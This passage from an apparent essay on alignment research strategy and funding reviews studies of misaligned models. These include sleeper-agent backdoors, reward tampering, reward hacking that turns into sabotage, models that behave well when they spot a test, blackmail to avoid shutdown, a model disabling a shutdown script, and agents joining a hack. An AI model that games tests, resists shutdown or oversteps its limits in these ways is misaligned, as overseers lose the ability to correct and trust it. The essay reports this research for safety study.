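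Interpretability is the largest category even though it has no agreed measure of success, which is hard to explain if researchers simply avoid problems that are hard to test. But it is doable in Fujimura's sense, because a student can download a small model, look inside it, produce a graph and submit a paper within months. This suggests that newcomers need a project they can finish and that reviewers will accept, but don't need a test of what they ultimately care about.

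To separate the explanations, researchers would need a comparison like the one with the engineered mice. They could take topics for which a benchmark or an open model appeared on a known date, match them with similar topics that got neither, and count first-time authors in both groups before and after. They would need monthly preprint counts, because annual conference figures cannot separate events a few months apart. To test the effect of money, they could look for a hard-to-test topic, such as agent foundations, that received a large grant but no new way of testing. If new authors arrived and stayed, money was enough. If the same few people published more, or the newcomers soon moved to topics where results can be scored, the lack of tests would be the better explanation.

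## What alignment researchers disagree about when a problem cannot yet be tested

About 1% of the people in technical AI safety work on agent foundations. Some researchers think this is far too few, and others think it is plenty. They have seen the same figures but disagree about what anyone can usefully do about a failure that nobody can yet produce and observe. Some want more people to work on such failures directly, mostly through theory. Others would rather correct the failures of existing models and keep learning as models improve. Still others build small, safe versions of a future problem that they can score today. Many people hold more than one of these views.

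### Why some researchers think the field is missing the problem

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI system will at some point quickly become capable in many areas it was not trained for, and that its good behaviour will not carry over to those areas as readily. He points out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and then humans became clever enough to invent birth control. He considers whether more than ten proposals would still work after such a change. He compares one of them, training a second system to report what the first one has learned, to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. The scans might explain vision well, then become useless once a primate invented language and abstract mathematics.

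Soares calls the problem "normally hard" and complains mainly that so few people work on it. He counted three to six people working on the kind of theory he favours, and guessed that at their past pace they would need a century. He would be more hopeful if 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas, even if he doubted each one. In the toy model's terms, he thinks *n* is far too small, although he accepts that *k* is small too.

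Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) explains how such neglect could arise, using the same joke about lost keys and a street light that LeCun told about provable methods. In the essay's example, two beginners, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks a hard one, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob picks an easier one, gets results, and keeps his funding. After this happens enough times, most people left in the field work on easy problems. Wentworth adds that newcomers often glimpse the hard part of a problem, see nowhere to start, and switch within seconds to an easier version.

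Wentworth admits that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones, so his story is not evidence that the field has chosen badly. He assumes that it has. A later reviewer of the post replied that much of what he criticises is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, which is essentially Medawar's defence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most general argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can survive their mistakes only while an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so their methods for a stronger system must work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tried them. An online supplement, reproduced in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, compares this to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see how he would behave as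 dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of how he would use real power. Developers could try to simulate the real temptation for an AI system, but they would need a theory of its mind to know whether the simulation was close enough, and they could not have tested that theory either.

### The case for learning from real models

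Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) raises the opposite worry, that researchers who work without experiments may fix on problems that never arise and overlook large ones that do. Anthropic therefore wants them to keep testing their ideas on real models, including the most capable ones. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside similarly argued in their 2022 series *Pragmatic AI Safety* that machine learning advances mainly through tinkering and measurement, and that safety researchers should therefore identify parts of the problem they can measure and improve.

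Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to this view after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features in the hope that people can understand each one. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged its progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. According to the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it learned little from better scores about what the tools were good for, and more from trying to use them. For example, it had expected detectors built from these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team then gave the tools lower priority. It now asks researchers to name a practical goal and a task on today's models that measures progress toward it, and to allow about two weeks for open-ended exploration before looking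 for such a task.

When the best available task is a very poor guide, the team usually recommends waiting until more capable models make a better task possible. Soares would presumably call this the central mistake, because he doubts that a better task will come in time. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another researcher objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Someone else replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both points can be true, but they don't determine how many people a young field should set aside for theory.

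In *A non-review*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, disputes that a sharp line separates safe systems from dangerous ones. He expects a long series of models, each a little more capable and more widely used than the last. If they developed a tendency to secretly pursue their own aims, he thinks people would see increasingly large failures well before a catastrophe. Everyone would miss the problem only if the models hid their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. A critic replies in the comments that developers might fix every failure they see and still miss one that appears only when a takeover would succeed.

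The best evidence for iteration is a run of recent successes. Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes in *Alignment is not solved* how the company measures misbehaviour. One AI model plays out scenarios meant to tempt the model under test, and another judges the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic's models improved greatly by this measure between May and November 2025. Serious misbehaviour by agents, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down, fell to essentially zero and stayed there after the researchers added some training data aimed at it.

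Leike nevertheless wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. His team had spent much of 2025 on tasks whose answers are a matter of judgement, and made little progress. He hopes people won't have to align a superintelligence directly. They would instead build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, whose work they can still check, and let it solve the rest of the problem. A commenter pointed out that human science relies on different groups making different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same ones.

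### Three kinds of stand-in

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers proposed the main substitutes for tests that cannot yet be run. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had suggested in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than laypeople but worse than experts. Laypeople then try to get good answers out of the model without expert help, and the experimenter checks those answers against what experts know. The laypeople stand in for future humans who supervise a system that knows more than they do and have no experts to check its answers.

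Bowman and colleagues used exam questions, and questions about passages that participants had too little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable model did better than either the model alone or people without it. Later experiments replaced the chat with a debate between two models. In *Debate with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), human judges who could not see the passage chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate had mixed results when the judge could see everything but was less capable than the debaters. Supervisors of a superhuman system would probably be in that position, so the encouraging result may not hold even across the experiments meant to stand in for supervising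 such a system.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the laypeople with a small model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels, to see whether it would copy the mistakes or do better than its teacher. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered,

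(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is what the large model achieves when it is trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, the median recovery on language tasks was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the training reinforced the student's own confident answers. Recovery was only about 10% on predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, a task much closer to real alignment training. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models may be very good at predicting human errors, and so more likely to copy them than GPT-4 was to copy a small model's. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the project in 2024, but Leike has since listed weak-to-strong generalisation among the areas where researchers can now measure progress, which makes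 it a candidate for automated research.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues argued for building "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular failure. Because researchers know what the failure is, they can clearly measure how well each attempt to detect or remove it works. AXRP's episode 39 (2024), a podcast interview with Hubinger, covers two early examples. In "Sleeper Agents", models wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, which lasted longest in the largest models. In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", researchers rewarded a model for flattery and other minor misconduct. The model then altered its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although nobody had trained it to do so.

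Experimenters deliberately built the flaws into the models in "Sleeper Agents", so a sceptic can object that removing them may be easier or harder than removing a flaw that arose by itself. DeepMind's team shares this worry and holds projects on constructed models to a higher standard, because such projects may be studying artificial quirks. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, sees the deliberate construction as the main advantage, because with a naturally misaligned model there may be no way to tell whether a fix has worked.

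### A blind audit and a misalignment nobody trained in

Two experiments from 2025 brought stand-ins closer to real conditions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find an aim that a model was hiding. They invented 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and attributed them to reward models, which score a model's answers in place of human raters during training. They trained a model on fictional documents describing these preferences, then rewarded it for satisfying most of them. The model went on to satisfy the few left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

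Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something about it was worrying. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data all found the aim. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it. In a follow-up, Anthropic gave the task to an AI investigator, which succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when it combined findings from many separate investigations.

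The audit shows that people can sometimes uncover a concealed aim without being told what to look for. It was easier than a real case because the teams knew there was something to find, and because the training data included documents about the tastes the model was exploiting. No such documents would exist for an aim that arose by accident. The fourth team's failure suggests that outside auditors need more than the ability to chat with the model, but this is evidence from only one team.

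*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) addressed the complaint about artificial flaws. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, as when a program appears to pass its tests but doesn't work. The Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training that they knew allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and, in 12% of trials, tried to sabotage research on detecting reward hacking.

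Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in place when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model had been learning that it was the kind of system that breaks rules, and that permission stopped it from learning this. Anthropic has since used this method, called inoculation prompting, to train its commercial models.

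This is stronger evidence than the sleeper agents about how misalignment might arise, because the experimenters rewarded only the cheating. But they also taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it. Hubinger, who worked on the study, also calls it an easy version of the problem. The researchers could read the model's bad reasoning, so they could tell whether their remedies worked.

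### When a model recognises the test

Both experiments would have been harder to interpret if the models had behaved well whenever they suspected a test. Commercial models have already done this. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. According to DeepMind, the model had become better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic adjusted the model's internal activity to weaken that recognition, and misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. This kind of correction is uncertain because changing a model's internal activity can have side effects that look like its true behaviour.

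The problem continued in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February, describes a preliminary check by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. Apollo saw no severe misalignment, but the model's outputs mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, so training on text about the field's methods could be enough to raise a model's safety score.

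A test for hidden flaws quickly loses its value as models recognise it more often. Suppose that one model in five has a hidden flaw. Suppose also that a test reveals the flaw 90% of the time if the model does not recognise the test, but never if it does. If models never recognise the test, a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being flawed. That chance rises to 12% if models recognise the test half the time, and to 18.5% if they recognise it 90% of the time, which is close to the 20% chance before testing.

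Leike thinks the effect on Anthropic's results has been fairly small. His team found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, and the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. If the earlier improvements had come entirely from the model behaving well when it suspected a test, its behaviour should have got worse. He says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

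### Do results carry over to more capable systems?

The dispute over stand-ins comes down largely to one unknown, the chance that what works on them will also work on the systems people fear. The toy model shows how much depends on it. Suppose that the 80 researchers on the test-poor problem can either work on it directly (*k* = 0.01) or work on a stand-in (*k* = 0.05). With probability *q*, results from the stand-in carry over in full, and otherwise they are worthless. If *m* people work on the stand-in, the expected value is

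4[1 − *q*e^(−0.8 − 0.04*m*) − (1 − *q*)e^(−0.8 + 0.01*m*)]

which is highest when *m* = 20 ln(4*q*/(1 − *q*)), within the limits of 0 and 80.

| Chance that results carry over | Best number on stand-in / direct work | Expected value | Value if all 80 use the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 / 80 | 2.20 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 28 / 52 | 2.52 | 1.96 |
| 80% | 55 / 25 | 3.22 | 3.14 |
| 95% | 80 / 0 | 3.73 | 3.73 |

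Anyone who puts the chance that work on the stand-in carries over to the real problem between 20% and about 93% should want some researchers working on the stand-in and others working on the real problem directly. But people also disagree about how much progress direct work makes. Someone who distrusts theory without experiments might think it makes only a tenth of the assumed progress. In that case, the first researcher should move to the stand-in once the chance of carry-over exceeds 2%, rather than 20%.

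There is some evidence that lessons do carry over. Inoculation prompting went from an experimental model to commercial ones, and Anthropic's remedy for serious misbehaviour by agents kept working in later, more capable models. Hubinger and his co-authors also argued in early 2023 that training a model only to predict text would not by itself produce a misaligned agent. Nothing has contradicted this as models have become much larger, and Hubinger has lowered his estimate of the chance that such training leads to catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%.

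But all these steps were from one generation of models to the next, when people could still judge the results. Hubinger remains most worried about models trained to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a business for profit, because such training would reward gathering resources and influence. There had been little of it by the end of 2025, so he wants to study it in model organisms first. Improvements can also reverse. Großmann cites experiments in which training a model harder against an imperfect measure of quality first raised its true quality and then lowered it, so a researcher who saw only the early results would have predicted the wrong outcome.

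Stand-ins can also raise false alarms. DeepMind's researchers saw the model Gemini disable a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work. They traced this to confusion about which instruction took priority. Once they told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Real incidents have not settled the disagreement. Großmann describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. AI agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and took part anyway. On Barak's view, we should expect visible failures like this, well short of catastrophe. His critics can reply that developers knew about this kind of failure and had not prevented it.

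### What would change their minds

Some people have become less worried about alignment because they are impressed by how well current models behave. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), whose position paper separates several meanings of "AI alignment", would urge caution, because a model that reliably does its tasks might still seek control. Progress on reliability can even make a misaligned system more dangerous by making it more competent.

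Good results from today's models would do little to persuade Soares, because he never predicted bad ones. He wrote in 2022 that he did not expect much more advance evidence than researchers already had. If his theory and Barak's both predict well-behaved models now, good behaviour is not evidence for one over the other. A critic of Barak's said it would count for something if companies got failures close to zero on tests within their models' abilities, or if researchers fully explained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. Neither result would probably change this critic's overall view, and another commenter warned that reducing a failure rate can look like progress when it isn't. This side would be more persuaded by a theory that correctly predicted, several times and before training began, how a model's aims would change after a large jump in ability.

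People who trust iteration should become much more worried if a new model shows a serious failure that earlier models gave no sign of. They should also worry if interpretability researchers find that an older model hid an aim while passing every test, since Barak thinks a model is unlikely to hide an aim and wait for its successors.

Researchers could check how well stand-ins predict real cases by ranking several remedies on a deliberately misaligned model, then trying the same remedies on a model that had gone wrong by accident. If the rankings agreed across several such pairs, and across models of increasing ability, DeepMind's team would have less reason to distrust constructed cases. If the best remedies on the stand-ins regularly did badly on the accidental cases, Hubinger's plan to test training methods on stand-ins beforehand would look much weaker. *Balancing rigor and utility* criticises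 DeepMind's approach for not explaining how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking its goal, and repeating these comparisons would be one way. The comparisons could not extend to systems whose work people can no longer judge. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

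## What funders can do

Funders can pay for direct work on a feared failure, for work on stand-ins for it, or for both, but only if researchers are willing to change what they study for money. Economists have measured this willingness, mostly in medicine, and found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to switch topics.

### The price of changing a scientist's subject

The NIH runs open competitions, in which scientists propose whatever they like, and targeted calls, which reserve money for a topic the agency has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the targeted calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. He scored how similar each call was to the earlier papers of about 140,000 scientists who might have applied, which gave about 20 million scientist-call pairs. He then estimated how the chance of applying changed with this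 similarity and with the amount of money offered, adjusting for how many competitors each scientist could expect.

On average, a scientist applied to about one in 1,800 calls for proposals. More money raised the chance of applying somewhat, but similarity between the call and the scientist's earlier work raised it much more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

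Comparing the two effects shows how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their current work. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, for a move of one standard deviation. Myers shows how small that move is with the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a close next project, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. The virologist would need about four times the expected funding to find the second project as attractive as the first.

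By these figures, an ordinary grant is about $333,000 a year, since adding $1 million makes it four times as large. A funder who wanted ten average scientists to make such a move for four years would spend about $53 million instead of $13 million. Some of the extra money would pay for equipment, since a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. The rest would compensate scientists for leaving work they know and like.

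The NIH pays a much smaller premium. In Myers's data, first-year awards under targeted calls were about 9% larger than comparable open awards, or about 22% larger when the same scientist had received both. The calls still attracted about 25 applications each, presumably because most applicants already worked on related topics. A funder therefore can't infer from a large number of applications that a call has drawn newcomers.

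Researchers who move to a funder's topic may not stay there. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, note that the winners in Myers's study first published close to the topic of the call, but drifted away after a few years. Their own study covers 21 targeted calls by a Swedish foundation from 2011 to 2018, with 1,234 applications and 152 grants. Over the following five years, applicants' papers moved towards the topic by 12% of a standard deviation more than those of similar scientists who had not applied, but winners moved no further than unsuccessful applicants.

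Writing the application may itself have changed what researchers worked on, in which case announcing a call for proposals shifts research more than funding the winners does. Or the applicants may already have been moving toward the call's topic. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with non-applicants who had worked on similar topics and found no sign that the two groups had been diverging before the call, but they could not observe unpublished plans. With so few winners, they could also have missed a modest effect of the grants.

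### Longer grants and room for failure

A funder can also change the terms on which scientists work without asking them to change subject. The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who relied mainly on NIH funding. A standard NIH grant paid for a specified project for three to five years. The institute instead funded the scientist for five years at a time, was lenient at the first review, and phased out its support over two years if it decided not to renew.

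Azoulay and his co-authors estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. The appointed scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had published before the appointment. The economists took the extra flops as a sign of greater risk-taking, since scientists who were simply better should have had fewer. But flops rose about as much as total output, so their share of the papers stayed roughly the same. The increase in hits is more striking because it was much larger than the increase in output.

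The appointments may not have caused the improvement, because Howard Hughes picks people it expects to do exceptionally well. The economists adjusted for the scientists' earlier publications, funding and other characteristics, but a selection panel can notice promise that does not show up in a publication record. And if the appointments did cause the improvement, nobody can tell which feature was responsible, because they also brought more money and fewer restrictions than an NIH grant.

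Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at 150 American universities how a hypothetical grant would change their research. They randomly varied the grant's size and length to separate the effects of the two. With a longer grant, professors were less inclined to hurry, but only those with tenure were more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

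Professors also put a low price on time. Myers and Tham describe the value of a grant of *A* dollars over *D* years as proportional to

*A*^0.8 × *D*^0.2

By this formula, someone with $1 million over five years would give up about $45,000 for a sixth year, close to the $50,000 average that Myers and Tham report. Perhaps professors expect to win another grant when the first one ends, so a single deadline matters little to them.

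This is compatible with the Howard Hughes result, because Myers and Tham asked about intentions, and a Howard Hughes appointment is different enough from an ordinary grant that it may have effects an extra year of funding does not. They conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than how the winners behave. The result for tenured professors suggests that a long grant will do little to help a junior researcher take on a problem that is slow to pay off if their job ends before the grant does.

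### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each explanation of neglect recommends spending on something different, and a funder who misjudges the cause may waste the money.

| Main obstacle | What to pay for | Sign that this is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can test an attempt | Test systems, and studies of whether they predict the real outcome | Researchers with secure jobs and money of their own avoid the problem too |
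| Rewards favour quick results | Long grants and jobs, with renewal that tolerates failure | Tenured people work on the problem, but junior people with the same interests do not |
| The problem is not ready | Several small, short projects | Rival groups name the same missing result or tool, and well-funded attempts stop at the same point |
| No community exists | Meetings, posts and institutes | People work on the problem separately, repeat each other's results and soon leave |

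Funders can use the toy model to estimate roughly what a test system might be worth. The number of researchers, *n*, and the progress each one makes, *k*, appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling *k* does as much good as doubling *n*. If 20 people already work on the test-poor problem, adding 20 more at Myers's price would cost an extra $20 million a year, so a test that doubled everyone's progress for less would be a better purchase.

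The test might also attract researchers without further payment. When both problems carry the same credit and *k* is 0.01, only one of the 100 researchers chooses the test-poor problem. Doubling *k* to 0.02 brings 34 people to it and raises the total value from 1.03 to 2.94. Doubling the credit instead would bring 42 people but raise the total to only 2.32, because each would still make slow progress.

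Small projects can show whether a problem is ready only if the funder knows what partial progress would look like. Suppose a funder thinks a problem is equally likely to be workable (*k* = 0.01) or nearly hopeless (*k* = 0.0001). If ten researchers try and none solves it, the chance that it is workable falls only from 50% to 47.5%, because ten people would probably fail even on a workable problem. Suppose instead that the funder can name an intermediate result that a project would reach half the time on a workable problem and 5% of the time on a nearly hopeless one. If five projects all failed to reach it, the chance would fall to about 4%. Agreeing on such a result may be the hardest part of the plan when a problem is hard to test.

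Meetings cost so little by comparison that a funder can reasonably try them before the cause is clear. To measure their effect, the funder should count how many participants later work with someone they met there, much as historians did for the relativists. Attendance figures would reveal little about that effect.

Several obstacles often occur together, and the signs in the table will not fully separate them. A funder could learn more by randomly assigning equally good applicants to two-year or five-year grants, then checking later who still works on the problem. If the funder expected 30% of the short-grant group and 50% of the long-grant group to remain, it would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the large federal science agencies set up units to evaluate new funding models. It concedes that there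 is more evidence about what is wrong with American science than about what would fix it.

### What alignment funders pay for

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment research. It gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In February 2025 it called for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, with about $40 million available.

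Besides considering proposals, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety staff pitch neglected work to potential grantees and support people founding new organisations, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's advertisement for a placement with the team. Fellows on the placement also assess possible projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability, which correspond roughly to a large *w*, a small *n* and a large *k* in the toy model. But nobody knows *k* for a test-poor problem, so the ranking of such projects depends heavily on a guess. With 20 people at work, lowering the guess for *k* from 0.01 to 0.001 makes one more researcher look only about an eighth as valuable.

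The British government's main programme is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Individual grants can reach £1 million, but even if these 60 projects received the whole fund, the average grant would be only £450,000.

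The programme is open to work that has no automatic score. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the programme's research priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with cryptography, computational complexity, game theory and probabilistic methods. Theorists in these subjects can check one another's proofs, although a proof about an idealised system may not hold for a real one. The order does not show how much money theory receives, and UK AISI warns that the amount of detail in its research agenda does not indicate importance.

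*The Alignment Project*, from the UK government, invites people to move into alignment from fields that may never have considered it. Myers found this kind of move expensive. At his price, £27 million (about $36 million) would cover the extra cost of moving only 12 scientists for three years, yet the programme found 60 projects to fund. Complexity theorists may be cheaper to move than virologists because they need no laboratory, or many of the grantees may already have been close to the subject. UK AISI could check by comparing grantees' papers from before and after the award with those of similar applicants who did not win, as Mancuso and Broström did in Sweden.

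*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains that UK AISI gives grantees cash, computing credits and advice from alignment experts, and adjusts this support to each project. The advice may help newcomers who would otherwise have no colleagues in the subject. In another programme, the Challenge Fund, UK AISI expects grantees to report progress against financial and non-financial performance metrics and to attend regular meetings. Such metrics can show that a project is on schedule, but when a problem is hard to test, they give little evidence of whether the research is getting closer to solving it.

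The future of the Alignment Project is less certain than its first year suggested. The government promised a second round, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave summer 2026 as the expected date. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* then announced that a similar programme was unlikely to run in 2026, though other academic grants would probably follow. A mathematician thinking of changing fields would reasonably want to know whether a second grant will follow the first.

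Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran a call for research on trustworthy AI that closed in May 2026. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered two sizes of grant, up to $1 million and from $1 million to $5 million or more, for projects lasting one to three years. Three years is only the median length of a grant at the universities that Myers and Tham surveyed, and much shorter than the nine years or more that novel papers needed before they were especially likely to become hits. The call therefore does little about short deadlines, although $5 million could pay for a substantial test system.

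ARIA, the British research agency where David Dalrymple works, has taken a different approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme launched in 2024. Researchers write a mathematical model of part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. An AI system must then prove that its plan meets the specification, and a much simpler program checks the proof. If this works, computers could check safety claims that people cannot test by experiment. The guarantee would be only as good as the model and the specification, so researchers would still need to test both against the world.

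### Would more money produce progress?

A sceptic can object that funding a field with no good way to test its results buys papers and little else. HIV vaccines and the doubling of the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 are both warnings. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* reports that the number of biomedical publications from American laboratories kept rising steadily after the NIH increase but did not accelerate rapidly. The extra money may therefore not even have bought many more papers. The article suggests that a gradual increase might have achieved more, because new people and facilities take time to arrive and costs rise in the meantime.

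Targeted grants have a mixed record. According to ACSH, an American science advocacy group, an early version of Myers's study found that winners of targeted calls produced 16–24% more publications than losers, with no difference in quality. The published version is more favourable, concluding that the extra cost of targeted research "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue these grants. Both versions measure success by publications, so neither can show whether the NIH got closer to solving the problems it targeted.

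Funders can pay for the tests a field lacks. A grant to build a better stand-in for accidental failures, or to check whether an existing one predicts them, gives other researchers something to work with even if it yields few papers. This helps less with failures that nobody can safely produce. For those, funders have to rely on proofs and other researchers' judgement, and should probably increase funding slowly enough for experienced researchers to criticise newcomers' work.

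### Dependence on a few funders

When one organisation supplies much of a field's money, its staff's opinions can become the field's agenda, and its changes of plan matter more. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving began to wind down its forecasting fund while it was still reviewing proposals for a call on AI and reasoning. It told applicants to expect fewer awards than it had announced, according to its *Request for Proposals*. Company money adds a different bias. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund and also sells the kind of system the grantees study.

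Having several funders helps unusual proposals only if the funders judge them independently. Suppose each funder would reject a good but unusual proposal 70% of the time. If five funders decide independently, all five will reject it only 17% of the time. If they rely on the same few advisers, all five will reject it close to 70% of the time. Alignment is a small field, so its funders probably share many advisers.

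A single large funder also has advantages. It can pay for a shared test system, or persuade groups to work with the same models, as Delbrück did with his phages. It could also protect unusual ideas by letting each reviewer approve one proposal that the others dislike. This would matter most for problems where reviewers have no test to settle their disagreement.

Funders don't fully control where their money leads. Azoulay and colleagues found that half of the patents that result from NIH grants are for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for (cited in Myers 2024, *The Economics of Science*). Such spillovers limit how far a funder can narrow a field, and a funder who judges a project only by its stated aim will miss part of what it achieved.

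## How training and careers steer researchers

Myers found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change subjects. Newcomers have not chosen one yet, so supervisors and training programmes can probably influence their choice for much less money.

The usual advice to newcomers is to start with an easy problem. Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, compares problems by their feasibility and by how much they would add to knowledge. He thinks a beginning graduate student needs an easy problem, because quick success builds confidence. The student's second problem can be more ambitious. Someone starting a laboratory will spend at least ten years on a field, and may look for a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects.

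This is sensible advice for each student, but it can tilt a whole field toward easy problems, especially if the field is growing fast. Technical AI safety, for example, roughly doubled in size between 2022 and 2025. If a field doubles every three years and nobody leaves, then at any time half of its members joined within the past three years. If newcomers all spend their first three years on easy problems, half the field is always working on them, even if everyone later moves on to harder ones.

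### Two projects and a deadline

Deadlines push newcomers in the same direction. Imagine a 12-week research fellowship that ends on the day of a conference deadline. Writing the paper takes two weeks, which leaves ten for research. The fellow can choose between two projects, and each attempt at either has a 20% chance of giving a publishable result. An attempt takes one week to test on the quick project and five weeks on the slow one, so the fellow has time for ten attempts at the first or two at the second. The chance that at least one attempt works is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10) on the quick project and 36% (1 − 0.8^2) on the slow one.

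| Time available, including two weeks of writing | Chance of a paper from the quick project | Chance of a paper from the slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 83% | 20% |
| 12 weeks | 89% | 36% |
| 12 weeks and a 6-month extension | over 99% | 79% |
| 12 weeks and a 12-month extension | over 99% | 93% |

If a result from the slow project were worth four times as much as one from the quick project, the field would gain more on average if the fellow chose the slow project, even with only 12 weeks (4 × 0.36 = 1.44, against 0.89). But a fellow who needs a paper to get the next job will choose the quick one.

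### The alignment pipeline

Many people now enter alignment research through fellowships of about this length. In MATS, one of the main programmes, newcomers work with experienced researchers in Berkeley or London. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process (2026). The summer programme had 100 mentors and lasted up to 12 weeks (MATS, *Summer 2026*), while the autumn one lasted ten. In the worked example, losing those two weeks nearly halves the slow project's chances and hardly affects the quick one's.

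| Programme | Length | Size | Where alumni go |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, then 6–12 months more for some | 120 fellows in summer 2026; 631 alumni | 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
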